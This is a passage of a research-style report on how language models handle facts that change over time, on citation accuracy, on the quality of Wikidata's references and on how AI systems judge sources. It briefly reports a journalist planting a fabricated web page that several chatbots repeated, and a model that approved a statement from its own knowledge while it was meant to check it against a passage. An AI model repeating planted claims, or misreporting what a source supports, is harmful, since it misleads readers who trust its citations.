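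Hossain and colleagues tested four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. Without a date, all four ranked the old name above the new one in 53% to 54% of handovers. The researchers then kept only the handovers in which the model gave the new name a reasonable probability once it had a date, which left 28% to 66% of them. Between 4.1% and 10.3% of these were conflicts. Most of the outdated rankings therefore had some other cause, often that the model had barely learned the newer name.

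For the conflicts, wording made a large difference:

- Putting a date such as "In 2022:" before the question made the newer name win in 61% to 81% of cases.
- Telling the model to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact did so in only 15% to 42%.

The first result is partly built into the experiment, because a case counts as a conflict only if a similar date has already produced the newer name. More surprisingly, a small change of wording stopped the date from producing that name in at least a fifth of cases for most of the models. The second result is more useful in practice, because most people who ask who the mayor is want the current mayor and don't add a year, and "current" was a much weaker cue than a year.

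Hossain and colleagues could not reliably predict which questions would cause a conflict. Their detector scored between 0.47 and 0.66 on the same scale as the drift probe, which is close to guessing. One model's conflicts also could not serve as a list of dangerous questions for the others, because all four models had a conflict on only six of the 1,287 handovers where at least one did.

*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) examines how a year in a question leads a language model to the right answer. It uses TempLAMA, a set of dated questions that Dhingra and colleagues built from Wikidata in 2022. For example, the correct answer for Cristiano Ronaldo's club is Real Madrid in 2010 and Juventus in 2020. Niwa and colleagues kept only facts for which a model gave different, correct answers for at least two years, so their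 results describe how recall works when it succeeds, not how often it succeeds.

In four models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the year in a question affected the answer by two routes. It changed the model's internal representation of the name "Cristiano Ronaldo", and it acted directly at the end of the question, where the model produces its answer. To test the first route, the representation of a name was copied from a question about one year into the same question about another. This made the first year's answer more probable and the second year's less probable, and hardly affected answers for other years.

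The year's effect seems to depend mostly on what the model has learned about the particular subject. A general "2020" signal, estimated from other people and clubs, produced at most about a quarter of the effect.

This differs from a Wikidata lookup, and the difference matters for premise 3. A Wikidata query for 2020 compares the year with each statement's start and end times, and it can return those times with the answer. In a language model, the year in the question makes one name more likely than another. Nobody has found a stored start or end date that the model uses to do this, so a correct answer for 2020 doesn't mean the model can give the dates when the fact began or ended.

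### Which year a model takes it to be

A question about the present contains no year, so the model must get one elsewhere. Chatbot developers often put today's date in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's question. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether including the date changes more than the year a model states.

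One way to measure which year a model treats as current is to ask it. Another is to have it continue phrases such as "In 2019 there" for different years. If "was" or "were" is more likely to come next than a present or future form, the model treats that year as past. The first year for which present and future forms are more likely is the current year implied by the model's grammar.

In 13 models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, the implied year was within 10 months of the training cutoff on average. When asked the year directly, the two such models examined most closely gave answers that were too early, such as 2011 and 2016, and that varied with the wording of the question. Instruction training then brought the stated year into line with the cutoff. The implied and stated years therefore roughly agree in a model that has not been changed since its training.

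When somebody tries to update a model, the year it states and the year its verb tenses imply can differ. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained a small version of the open model OLMo 2 to expect the year in its system prompt, then gave it each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250 as the current year. It stated the given year 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by its verb tenses matched in only 1.7% of cases and always stayed between 2019 and 2030.

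Newer models showed the same split. All those below come from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 families.

| Model | Stated year matched the prompt | Year implied by tense matched the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |
| Gemma3-12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma3-27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |

The 351-year range makes this a severe test, and ordinary chatbots don't have to pretend that it is 1900. The largest Qwen model did far better than the smaller one, so the gap may narrow in larger systems. But changing the weights didn't solve the problem either. An edit aimed at verb tense moved the implied year to within six years of the target in all eight attempts but left the stated year at 2022 or 2023. An edit aimed at the stated year had the opposite effect.

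If facts behave at all like verb tenses, this helps explain the answer "As of December 2026, Hall is the mayor". The date comes from the system prompt and the name comes from the weights, and nothing connects the two. This is an inference, because van Adrichem and colleagues tested grammar, not officeholders. It fits Hossain and colleagues' finding that telling a model to be up to date often fails to make it produce a newer name it has learned.

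### Marking the dates as well as the answer

Most tests of how language models handle facts that change over time check only the answer, so a model that correctly names Sweden's king but gives the wrong year for his accession would get full marks. Kim and colleagues built TDBench, which also grades the dates.

TDBench starts from tables in which each row has a start and an end date, such as a list of national leaders. A program selects a row and generates a database query with a condition on time, which a language model turns into an ordinary question. The query also determines which date the tested model must use. For example, a model asked which president of Brazil left office four months before 1 May 2019 should answer Michel Temer and give 1 January 2019 as the end of his term. Kim and colleagues told the tested models to state the dates they relied on. Another model marked the responses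 and agreed with human judgement 91.1% of the time.

They tested eight models released between 2022 and 2024. On questions about the current state of affairs, drawn from Wikipedia, the models named the right person or thing 56.9% of the time on average. They got both the answer and its dates right only 35.2% of the time, a drop of 21.7 percentage points. Results varied by subject and by model:

| Model and subject | Right answer | Right answer and dates |
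|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Wikipedia | 73.9% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Wikipedia | 64.6% | 56.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B, Wikipedia | 69.3% | 32.8% |
| Average of eight models, same-sex marriage law | 83.5% | 40.7% |
| Average of eight models, Netflix shows | 28.6% | 22.4% |

GPT-4o gave the most correct answers about Wikipedia's subjects, but Llama 3.1 was more often right about both the answer and the dates. The gap was largest on the law questions, perhaps because it is easier to guess whether same-sex marriage is legal in a country than when a law took effect.

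Today's models would surely score higher. But the gap matters for premise 3 because it shows that a model can state a correct fact with an invented date. Requiring a date for each claim would have made the tested models write more dates, many of them wrong. A reader who used a wrong date to judge a claim would have been worse off than with no date.

Dated records helped the models less than one might expect. In another part of the test, Kim and colleagues supplied relevant and irrelevant rows of the table along with questions about many kinds of time relations. On questions with a single answer, the models got both the answer and the dates right between 26% and 57% of the time. They handled conditions on when something started better than conditions on when it ended.

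Adding passages from Wikipedia made four of the eight models less accurate on questions such as who led the host country during the 1988 Summer Olympics. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 67.2% to 35.4%, though GPT-4o's rose from 79.3% to 89.9%. Kim and colleagues found that the search often returned passages on the right subject but from the wrong period. Search engines match topics well, but a page about a country's current president is on the same topic as one about its president in 1988.

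### Voting rules in November 2026

States United's *AI and Elections* explains that registration deadlines, postal voting procedures and polling places in the United States vary from place to place and change with every election cycle. An official page about the previous election may still be online and accurate about that election, yet give a deadline that no longer applies.

McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports on a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools. The American broadcaster NPR published the report on 2 November 2026, the day before the midterm elections. The Dewey Square Group ran the test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, using questions that voters commonly ask. In the October results, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9%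 of the answers about how, when and where to vote were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

Accuracy varied more by chatbot than by question. Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. Claude once gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones. Late deadlines are more harmful than early ones because a voter who relies on them may register too late. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

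The figures combine outdated answers with answers that were wrong for other reasons, so they don't measure how often outdated information caused the error. A chatbot might take a deadline from an old page, but it might also confuse two states or give the online registration deadline instead of the in-person one.

Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, counts 1,571,181 citations across the study's 151,872 answers, or about ten per answer, so a lack of citations was not the problem. A reader looking up a registration deadline needs to know which election it applies to. A retrieval date of October 2026 beside a page about the 2024 election would not reveal that the deadline was for an earlier election, and might well hide it.

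## How good Wikidata's references are, and where they are thin

Wikidata is a natural place to start testing premise 4, that a reader who has the source and the date can judge the claim. Its editors have already attached references to hundreds of millions of statements. If references are often missing, irrelevant or poor, a field for them gives readers little to judge by.

### How many statements have a reference

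In two large random samples of Wikidata, about 77% of statements had at least one reference. Amaral and colleagues drew a fifth of the items at random from a copy dated 16 April 2020. Of the 195.9 million statements on those items, 151.6 million had a reference. *RQSS* (Hosseini Beghaeiraveri, Gray and McNeill, 2024) describes a program that scores Wikidata's references and applies it to a copy from 3 January 2022. Its largest random sample had 12.2 million statements.

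They also give a figure of "more than 73%" for all of Wikidata, taken from an online tally that they consulted in August 2022 and that later stopped producing sensible numbers. The gap between 77% and 73% therefore probably reflects different counting methods rather than a decline.

The share varies far more by subject than by year. Besides the random samples, Hosseini Beghaeiraveri and colleagues examined three subjects that groups of Wikidata editors work on together: ships, music, and genes and proteins (the "Gene Wiki" project).

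| Sample, January 2022 | Statements | With at least one reference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships | 1,116,976 | 301,290 | 27% |
| Music | 12,743,480 | 6,348,140 | 50% |
| Gene Wiki | 97,062,660 | 63,521,696 | 65% |
| Largest random sample | 12,231,380 | 9,392,549 | 77% |

Wikidata's rules don't require a reference for every statement. Nobody separated out the exempt statements, so the 73% of ship statements without a reference is not the share that break the rules.

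But the 27% figure may also overstate how well the ships are referenced, because it counts any reference, including those that only record an import from Wikipedia. Many references in the ships sample lead to another item within Wikidata. Hosseini Beghaeiraveri and colleagues argue that a statement about the power of a nuclear ship's engine should instead cite something like a government document, an encyclopedia or a military magazine.

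### Why the average is so high

The makeup of Wikidata helps explain why all three areas fall below the random samples. The most common kind of item is the scholarly article, followed by galaxies and stars. Schuster, Anjomshoaa and Polleres (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability and Scientific Rigor of References in Wikidata*, count over 44 million items for scholarly articles in September 2024, when Wikidata had some 113 million items.

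These items are easy to reference because a bot can copy a paper's title, authors, journal and date from PubMed, the American database of medical literature, and attach the same PubMed record to each statement as its reference. Schuster and colleagues found PubMed identifiers in 29.6 million references as of September 2022 and suggest that a bot added them.

The pattern of sharing fits this explanation. In the largest random sample, 70% of references supported more than one statement, compared with 30% in the music sample and 27% in the ships sample. Amaral and colleagues found one reference to an astronomical catalogue that supported over 1.5 million statements, and another, recording an import from the Cebuano-language Wikipedia, that supported over 700,000.

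Hosseini Beghaeiraveri and colleagues estimated the role of bots by checking who last edited each fact's references. In the random samples, the last editor was a person about 43% of the time, less often than for facts about ships or music. They counted any account without "bot" in its name as a person, so the true share is probably lower.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that half of all statements described papers and 95% of those had a reference. An overall share of 77% would then mean that only 59% of the other statements had one. The real proportions are unknown, but somebody who looks up a ship or a song can't assume the overall average applies.

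The same bulk imports determine what the references lead to. Of the 550,455 distinct sources in the largest random sample, 65% were well-known datasets, 3% were scholarly articles, and almost none were books or magazines. The program couldn't classify the remaining 32%. It failed to classify 97% of sources for music and 99% for ships, because it recognised web addresses only from the researchers' list of datasets, so the unclassified sources could include both archives and personal blogs.

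Many of these datasets are meant for software. When Amaral and colleagues opened a sample of 18,000 web addresses from references, 68% returned JSON, a format programs use to exchange data. A biologist might make sense of such a page, but most readers would not. A language model could read it for them, which might make Wikidata's references more useful.

The scientific papers that Wikidata cites come from journals of mixed standing. Schuster and colleagues compared the journals cited in Wikidata with those in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly publications. They ranked journals by h-index, the largest number h such that h of the journal's articles have at least h citations each. In every field, a smaller share of Wikidata's citations went to journals with an h-index above 100. In the social sciences, that share was only about a third.

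This is weak evidence of poor sources, because the papers Wikidata cites from lesser journals were cited unusually often. Editors may be choosing good papers wherever they appear. Schuster and colleagues also suggest that some authors may add their own work to Wikidata to make it more visible.

Wikidata's references are weaker on dates. Editors and bots have entered a retrieval date more than 80 million times, but a program can't easily supply the source's own date, because 96% of the web addresses in the largest random sample did not report when the page last changed. The page itself may display a date, but someone has to read it.

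### Support and authority, measured separately

Two teams have assessed the quality of Wikidata's references. In *Provenance Information in a Collaborative Knowledge Graph*, Piscopo, Kaffee and colleagues (2017) paid online workers to judge references for fewer than 300 statements. They then trained a program on those judgments and used it to rate all of Wikidata's references to external web pages in English. According to the summary in *RQSS*, about 70% were relevant and 80% authoritative.

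Amaral and colleagues, who include three members of the first team, extended this to six languages and to references without their own web address. If a reference gave only a catalogue number or a database name, they worked out an address from it. They then drew 385 references at random for each language, 2,310 in all, and for each reference picked one statement it was meant to support.

"Relevant" here means roughly what this comparison calls support. Workers saw a statement and a web page and said whether the page contained the statement's subject, property and value. Five workers judged each reference, and the majority decided. For pages in JSON, a program checked for the values first and sent the workers only the cases where it found no match. This settled 71% of the English references but only 8% of the Dutch ones.

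To assess authority, the researchers had workers identify the type of author and publisher behind each page, rather than say whom they trusted. A fixed table then classified the page based on those answers. It counted pages by government agencies and academic publishers as authoritative. It excluded self-published pages and anything written collectively by anonymous users, so every reference to Wikipedia failed automatically.

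| Language of the source | Relevant | Authoritative | Typical sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 94.8% | 42.6% | A Wikimedia tool for listed monuments; the national library |
| Spanish | 93.3% | 55.3% | Wikipedia; biological and scientific databases |
| Japanese | 92.7% | 52.5% | Wikipedia; an international library file of names |
| English | 91.2% | 90.9% | Biological and scientific databases |
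| Portuguese | 91.2% | 65.7% | Wikipedia; the same library file |
| Dutch | 87.3% | 94.8% | Museums, archives and heritage centres |
| All six | 91.7% | 67.0% | |

The table published by Amaral and colleagues lists 57.4% of Swedish references as authoritative and 42.6% as not, but the two numbers seem to be swapped, so this report uses 42.6% as the authoritative share. The overall figure of 67.0% works out only with that share. Also, 57.1% of the Swedish references were self-published, and the researchers' rules never accept self-published references as authoritative.

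With that correction, the Swedish references are the most relevant of the six groups and the least authoritative, while the Dutch are the most authoritative and the least relevant. This is probably because of how the references were created. If a bot copies a monument's location from a Wikimedia list and cites the list, the list will almost certainly contain the location. Consistent with this, 98% of references to Wikipedia imports were relevant. That high score shows that the copying worked, but it gives a reader no more reason to believe the fact, so Wikidata's rule that an import from Wikipedia doesn't count as a source is sensible.

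At the other extreme, only 26% of references that named a source without a direct link or catalogue number were relevant. Most of these sources were databases, and the address the researchers derived often led to a home page. The database may well have contained the fact, but the workers couldn't find it, and an ordinary reader would have the same trouble.

A reader needs a source that is both relevant and authoritative. The researchers don't report how many references were both, but 8.3% were not relevant and 33.0% were not authoritative, so between 59% and 67% must have been both.

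That range doesn't describe Wikidata as a whole, because each language supplied the same number of references, although English accounts for most of Wikidata's references and Japanese for about 0.2%. The English figures are a better guide to the average reference, and they imply that at least 82% passed both tests. The lower figures matter to people who rely on sources in the other languages.

The study's method makes the references look better than a reader would find them. The researchers sampled only from the 87% of web addresses that opened. If the rest counted as failures, relevance would fall from 92% to roughly 80%. The sample also gave every reference equal weight, regardless of how many statements it supported. Three of the five web addresses shared by the most references returned errors, including a file of American place names cited in about 6,300 references.

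The workers agreed only moderately on relevance, scoring 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For English, the score was only 0.40. Amaral and colleagues attribute this to the subject matter, since some workers could tell from a gene's name which protein it encodes and others had to read the whole page.

The rules for authority are also crude, because they depend on the type of publisher and not on how reliable it has been on the subject. The quiz website that misdated Balzac's death would probably count as authoritative if a company ran it.

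The 2017 figure for relevance (70%) isn't comparable with the 2021 figure (92%), because the first study covered only English pages and used a program to make most of the judgments. Some of the rise may be progress, since editors were replacing poor references during those years.

The 92% is also higher than the 39% to 77% that Onweller and colleagues found for the citations of commercial language models. Part of the difference is that a Wikidata statement contains one simple fact, whereas a model's sentence often contains several. A model that wrote one fact at a time and copied it from the page it cited would presumably also score well, for the same reason that Wikipedia imports do.

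None of these studies tested whether the statements were true. *RQSS* gives Wikidata's references an average of 0.99 out of 1 for "accuracy", but its program checks only their form, such as whether a reference has the right structure and a catalogue number has the right pattern of characters. A well-formed reference to a book that has the fact wrong would still get full marks.

Hosseini Beghaeiraveri and colleagues define a stricter test, in which experts would prepare correct references for a set of statements and compare them with Wikidata's. They left it out of the program because it requires human judgment. They mention one earlier check of whether statements were true, in which Färber and others compared Wikidata and four similar databases with 100 facts about people from the German National Library's records. That sample is tiny and covers only people, and prominent people are probably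 among the best-documented subjects in Wikidata.

### One source per statement

Few Wikidata statements give a second source for readers who doubt the first. In the largest random sample, just under 1% of the 9.4 million referenced statements (90,684) had more than one source.

| Sample, January 2022 | Referenced statements with more than one reference |
|---|---|
| Ships | 5.3% |
| Music | 6.2% |
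| Gene Wiki | 3.6% |
| Largest random sample | 1.0% |

Ships and music have the lowest coverage but the most second references. Hosseini Beghaeiraveri and colleagues suggest that people are more likely than bots to add another source to a statement that already has one. A bot that works through a single database can cite only that database. Exceptions include some Gene Wiki statements with more than 100 references.

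Some of the extra references may only repeat the first, so a reader can compare independent sources within Wikidata in at most 1% of cases. In the other 99%, the reader can accept the one source or search elsewhere.

Language limits the choice of sources further. In the random samples, the program found a source in a language other than English for only about 6% of referenced statements, compared with 38% for music. The real share may be higher, because the program couldn't identify the language of 63% of the sources in the random samples. Still, someone who reads only Portuguese often won't be able to use the reference.

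### Whose facts have sources

The most recent measurements compare how well editors have documented similar subjects from different countries. Nwachukwu, Meroño-Peñuela and Brandão (2026), in *SQuIREL*, score each item on six aspects, one of which is its references. They leave out imports from Wikipedia and other Wikimedia projects and calculate

reference score = (r + u) ÷ 2n, up to a maximum of 1

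where n is the number of statements on the item, r is the number of references attached to them, and u is the number of different references among these. A painting with ten statements that all share one reference to a museum's website scores (10 + 1) ÷ 20 = 0.55. If each statement had a different reference, the painting would score 1. The formula thus rewards variety, though it can't tell whether the sources are independent or any good.

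They applied it to 852 oil paintings from Brazil and 901 from France. The Brazilian scores cluster near zero, while the French ones spread widely. References are also very unevenly distributed within the Brazilian group, where most paintings have none and a small group has several. The Gini index, which runs from 0 when every item has the same score to nearly 1 when a single item has everything, is 0.85 for the Brazilian paintings and 0.46 for the French.

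The researchers sorted all the paintings into four groups by their scores on the six aspects. The poorest group contained 48% of the Brazilian paintings and none of the French ones. Items in that group have almost no references and almost no links from other items.

Nwachukwu and colleagues conclude that usable sources exist and that editors haven't drawn on them, so a lack of sources doesn't seem to be the main reason. The typical Brazilian painting has more links to outside catalogues than the typical French one, which shows that institutions have recorded these works. This would be fairly easy to fix, and a program could do much of it by looking up each painting in the catalogues.

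Wikidata's entries on writers show a similar gap. The study covers 1,822 Nigerian and 12,645 British writers, and the entries on British writers score higher on references and on all five other aspects. The group with the poorest entries contains 80% of the Nigerian men and 66% of the Nigerian women, but about a third of the British writers of either sex.

Gender has a smaller effect. References are slightly better for British men than for British women, but slightly better for Nigerian women than for Nigerian men. Nwachukwu and colleagues suggest that campaigns to improve coverage of women from under-represented regions may explain this, but they haven't confirmed it.

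For the writers, unlike the paintings, a lack of sources to cite may be a substantial part of the problem. The largest gap between the two countries is in links to outside catalogues, which tend to cover African literature poorly. We can't tell from the scores how much of the problem comes from missing sources and how much from editors' choices. The difference matters because a language model can fill the gaps by searching the web only where sources exist.

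### Checking references by machine

Wikidata has so many references that people can check only a small fraction. Amaral and colleagues used their 2,310 judged references to train programs that predict whether a reference is relevant and authoritative. The programs use clues such as the web domain, the form of the reference and the property of the statement, and don't look for the fact in the source.

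The best model, a small neural network, classified authority correctly 98.4% of the time. That isn't surprising, since authority in this study depends on the kind of publisher, which the web domain largely reveals.

The network judged relevance correctly 94.3% of the time, but 91.7% of the references were relevant, so a program that approved everything would have done almost as well. Its other published scores imply that it caught only about 55% of the irrelevant references. It had learned which kinds of reference tend to fail, which can help editors decide where to look, but it can't detect a wrong page on a good website.

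Later programs do read the source. Some turn the statement into an ordinary sentence, find the most relevant sentences on the cited page and check whether they support it. Adam and Kliegr (2024), in *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs*, use a language model for the last step. They give it a statement and a passage, tell it to use only the passage, and have it choose one of three answers: the passage contains direct proof, it contains some indications, or the statement can't be inferred from it. A statement passes only if the answer is direct proof.

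They tested this with the open model Llama 3 70B on 1,719 statements that biomedical abstracts supported and an equal number of false ones, made by swapping one term for another of the same type. The model passed 44% of the supported statements and 6% of the false ones, so 88% of the statements it passed were correct.

Half the statements in that test were false, whereas most Wikidata references are relevant, and this changes what the results would mean in practice. Suppose that the same rates applied to 1,000 references of which 917 supported their statements, as in the sample of Amaral and colleagues:

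| | Passed | Not passed |
|---|---|---|
| 917 references that support the statement | 407 | 510 |
| 83 references that don't | 5 | 78 |

About 99% of the references that passed would be good, but an editor checking the 588 that failed would find a real problem in only 13%. So a checker like this is useful for confirming references but poor at finding bad ones. Current models would surely recognise more of the good references, which would shorten the editor's list. But real errors may be harder to spot than randomly swapped terms, because a wrong reference usually concerns the right subject.

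Adam and Kliegr also used the method to find sources for Wikidata statements that lacked them. Wikidata had 53 statements about the Czech president Václav Havel with no reference, although its rules for those properties required one. One was that he had received the Gottlieb Duttweiler Prize. The system searched the web and, in about 15 seconds, found two pages that confirmed it, one of them a LinkedIn article about a later winner.

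For another award, the Concordia Prize, the model accepted a list on an astrology website's page with Havel's birth chart. The site is unlikely to have researched his prizes itself. Adding references this way would raise Wikidata's coverage and probably its relevance score, but make its sources worse.

A model told to use only the passage doesn't always do so, either. In a separate demonstration, an early version of GPT-4 had to check the statement that bioluminescence, the light that living things produce, differs from phosphorescence. The passage described the chemistry of bioluminescence. The model acknowledged that the passage didn't mention phosphorescence, but explained from its own knowledge how the two differ and approved the statement. The statement is true, but a reader who followed the reference would find nothing there about phosphorescence.

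## When sources are wrong, copied or scarce

A citation can be accurate even when the source itself is wrong, as with the quiz website that misdated Balzac's death. Readers who know the site may discount it, but others see only a source, a date and a matching sentence, which is all that premise 4 provides. The premise is similarly weak when several sources have copied one another or when a subject has hardly any sources.

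### What makes a source convincing to a model

The source a model shows a reader is often one it picked from several that disagree. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied this choice using questions on which web pages disagree, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model one paragraph arguing for yes and one arguing for no, and recorded which one its answer agreed with. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these pairings in which the model's answer agreed with it.

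The researchers then edited the paragraphs and repeated the contests. Adding a first line to say that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially, while adding scientific references made no difference or lowered it. The models date from 2023 and were given only the text, without each page's web address or publication date. The experiment therefore shows that references in the text didn't help a paragraph win, but not how the models would have treated a named source.

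Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, did name the sources. They gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, building or company, such as the person's nationality. One table might come from an invented government registry and the other from an invented social media account. Because everything was fictional, the models couldn't fall back on memory. The measure was how far the sources moved the answer:

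preference = P(answer A, with sources named) − P(answer A, with no sources named)

All 13 models favoured a claim with a named source over one without. Overall, they ranked government sources first, then newspapers, then private persons and social media accounts. Eleven models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

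This order is a reasonable starting point and a better guide than popularity, but it doesn't account for each source's track record. The fixed table that Amaral and colleagues used for Wikidata's sources has the same limitation.

When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", seven of the models gave it an average probability below 5%, even though the two conflicting claims were equally plausible. A reader would have received one answer with one source and no sign of the disagreement.

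### Planted pages and partisan sites

Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, tested how easily AI systems repeat false claims from a web page. He published an article on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a South Dakota championship he had invented. Germain recalls in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), the article took 20 minutes to write, and Claude did not repeat the claim.

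Nobody else had written about the subject, so nothing contradicted Germain. But a link would have helped the reader, because it would have led to the supposed champion's own website.

Links help less when a site is disguised. NewsGuard, which sells ratings of news sites, put election questions to seven chatbots in 2026. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site made to look like a local newspaper, and that only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem, and a partisan site can report a fact correctly. Still, a voter could not have learned from the site's name who ran it. Wikidata's format has an advantage here because "stated in" links to an item for the source, which can record the source's owner.

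Chatbots do better with well-known falsehoods. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by NPR and NewsGuard based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. One likely reason is that many pages refute prominent propaganda, while few discuss who owns a small website.

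Ordinary search engines are not a much higher standard either. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) scored the sites that AI and traditional search engines return, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses publishers. It placed most AI search engines between Bing and Google for credibility. Bing's lead came largely from links to its own site and to cambridge.org, so the comparison overstates Bing's credibility.

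The most detailed evidence comes from Iceland, which was due to vote in August 2026 on resuming talks to join the European Union. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) tested a planned public service for answering questions about the EU. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed its answers and flagged any source they considered unfit.

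Of 187 answers based on web searches, 65 (35%) cited at least one source that a reviewer flagged. Reviewers flagged about 10% of all cited sources, mostly as untrustworthy rather than irrelevant. They most often objected that a page came from a partisan outlet, was an opinion piece, or gave a secondhand account of something a primary source could have shown.

Answers with a flagged source were about as likely as the others to address the question and read well, and the differences were not statistically significant. Good writing in an answer is therefore no evidence that its sources are sound. Two reviewers independently flagged a source in only six answers, so the flags are individual opinions.

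### Rating the sources

Giving a model a list of reliable sites in its instructions has little effect on its own. Einarsson and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro answer 287 questions with and without such a list. The share of citations that went to listed sites rose from 12% without the list to only 21% with it. These figures measure compliance, not quality, since a site that isn't on the list may still be good.

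A rating has more force if software applies it before the model reads anything. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply each page's similarity to the question by a weight λ for its type of source:

score(question, page) = similarity(question, page) × λ(source)

In a hypothetical example, a health agency's page with a similarity of 0.7, multiplied by a weight of 0.9, scores 0.63 and outranks a blog post with a similarity of 0.8 and a weight of 0.5, which scores 0.40. In a test on 120 health documents, this weighting raised the share of good results among the first five from 0.48 to 0.72. But those documents had labels identifying the weak sources, which pages on the open web lack.

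A language model could try to supply the labels, but it may have little information about a new site. In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026), Llama 3.3 gave gooddaytemple.com a low rating because it could find no information about the site. Media Bias/Fact Check also rates the site low, but the model might have given an excellent new local newspaper a low rating for the same reason. It also misjudged migrationcenter.co.uk because it mistook the site for a visa and immigration service.

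Dong and colleagues at Google had earlier proposed judging a site by the accuracy of its facts instead of its reputation (*Knowledge-Based Trust*, 2015). They used software to extract triples from web pages and estimated what share of each site's triples were correct. A triple can be false because the page is wrong or because the software extracted it incorrectly, so their statistical model estimates the two kinds of error separately. They applied it to 2.8 billion extracted triples and scored 119 million pages.

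This method suits the comparison with Wikidata because it treats a page as a collection of separate claims and can rate an obscure site highly if it is accurate. But a site's average accuracy doesn't show whether a particular claim is true. A quiz website that gets most dates right would score highly even if it gave the wrong day for Balzac's death. Someone could also raise a site's score with correct facts and then add a false one.

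### What ranks record about a dispute

Wikidata editors handle errors by ranking individual statements. For example, they deprecated the wrong date for Balzac's death. The argument for copying Wikidata's format omits ranks. Adding them seems an easy improvement, though how much readers could learn from them depends on how consistently editors use them.

Di Pasquale, Pasqual and colleagues, in *On assessing weaker logical status claims in Wikidata Cultural Heritage records*, examined more than five million items on artworks, texts, films, stars and galaxies, along with a random sample from the rest of Wikidata. They found that editors rank one statement below another for quite different reasons:

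- The fact was once true, as when a print passed out of copyright.
- Opinion has changed, as when astronomers came to regard the object 15 Orionis as a star and no longer just as a source of infrared light.
- Nothing is wrong with the statement, but editors favour another version, as when they rank a book's original title above its translations.

Deprecating a value that was correct for its time breaks Wikidata's rule. Editors also treat rejected opinions inconsistently. They have given preferred rank to Gianfrancesco Penni as the painter of *Madonna with the Blue Diadem* and left the older attribution to Raphael at normal rank, but elsewhere they have deprecated discarded attributions. A reader who saw Raphael at normal rank couldn't tell whether the attribution had been rejected or he was a joint painter.

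A qualifier giving the reason for a rank would clear this up, but editors rarely add one. In the random sample, about 1% of deprecated statements had such a qualifier. The share was much higher for cultural items, from 25% for visual art to 65% for films and recordings, and practically zero for stars and galaxies.

Di Pasquale and colleagues found disputes that Wikidata doesn't record at all when they compared its entries for paintings with the RKD's image database. The RKD, the Netherlands Institute for Art History, deliberately keeps attributions that scholars have rejected.

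| | RKD database | Wikidata, 17th to 20th century paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 267,238 | 501,049 |
| Recorded attributions | 317,165 | 340,661 |
| Discarded attributions | 27,247 | 448 |
| Share discarded | 8.6% | 0.13% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Wikidata. The two sets contain different paintings, since the researchers excluded works linked to the RKD from the Wikidata set, and attribution is the RKD's speciality. The table also omits disputes in which editors gave two rival painters the same normal rank, because both then counted as current. But these problems are unlikely to explain all of the gap, which is more than sixtyfold.

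Most disputed attributions in Wikidata therefore probably look settled. A deprecated rank is useful when present, as it is for Balzac, but its absence is only weak evidence that experts agree. Di Pasquale and colleagues propose requiring editors to give a reason for every preferred or deprecated rank and to record their certainty separately, on a scale of five or seven steps. Readers would learn more from this than from three ranks, provided editors supplied the information.

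### Copies that look like confirmation

People who distrust a source usually look for a second one, but this helps only if the second didn't take the fact from the first. Eric Randall's 2014 *New Yorker* article *How a Raccoon Became an Aardvark* describes a case from Wikipedia that shows how hard such copying can be to spot.

In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. He added that it was also known as a Brazilian aardvark, a name he had made up. The *Independent* and the *Daily Mail* later used the name, as did a book published by the University of Chicago. By 2014, Wikipedia's article cited a 2010 article in the *Telegraph* as evidence for the name.

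Anyone who checked that citation would have found the name in a national newspaper article dated 2010, and the date made the article look like fresh confirmation. Comparing the dates exposed the loop, because Randall found no use of the name before the July 2008 edit, and Wikipedia's public history shows when Breves made that edit.

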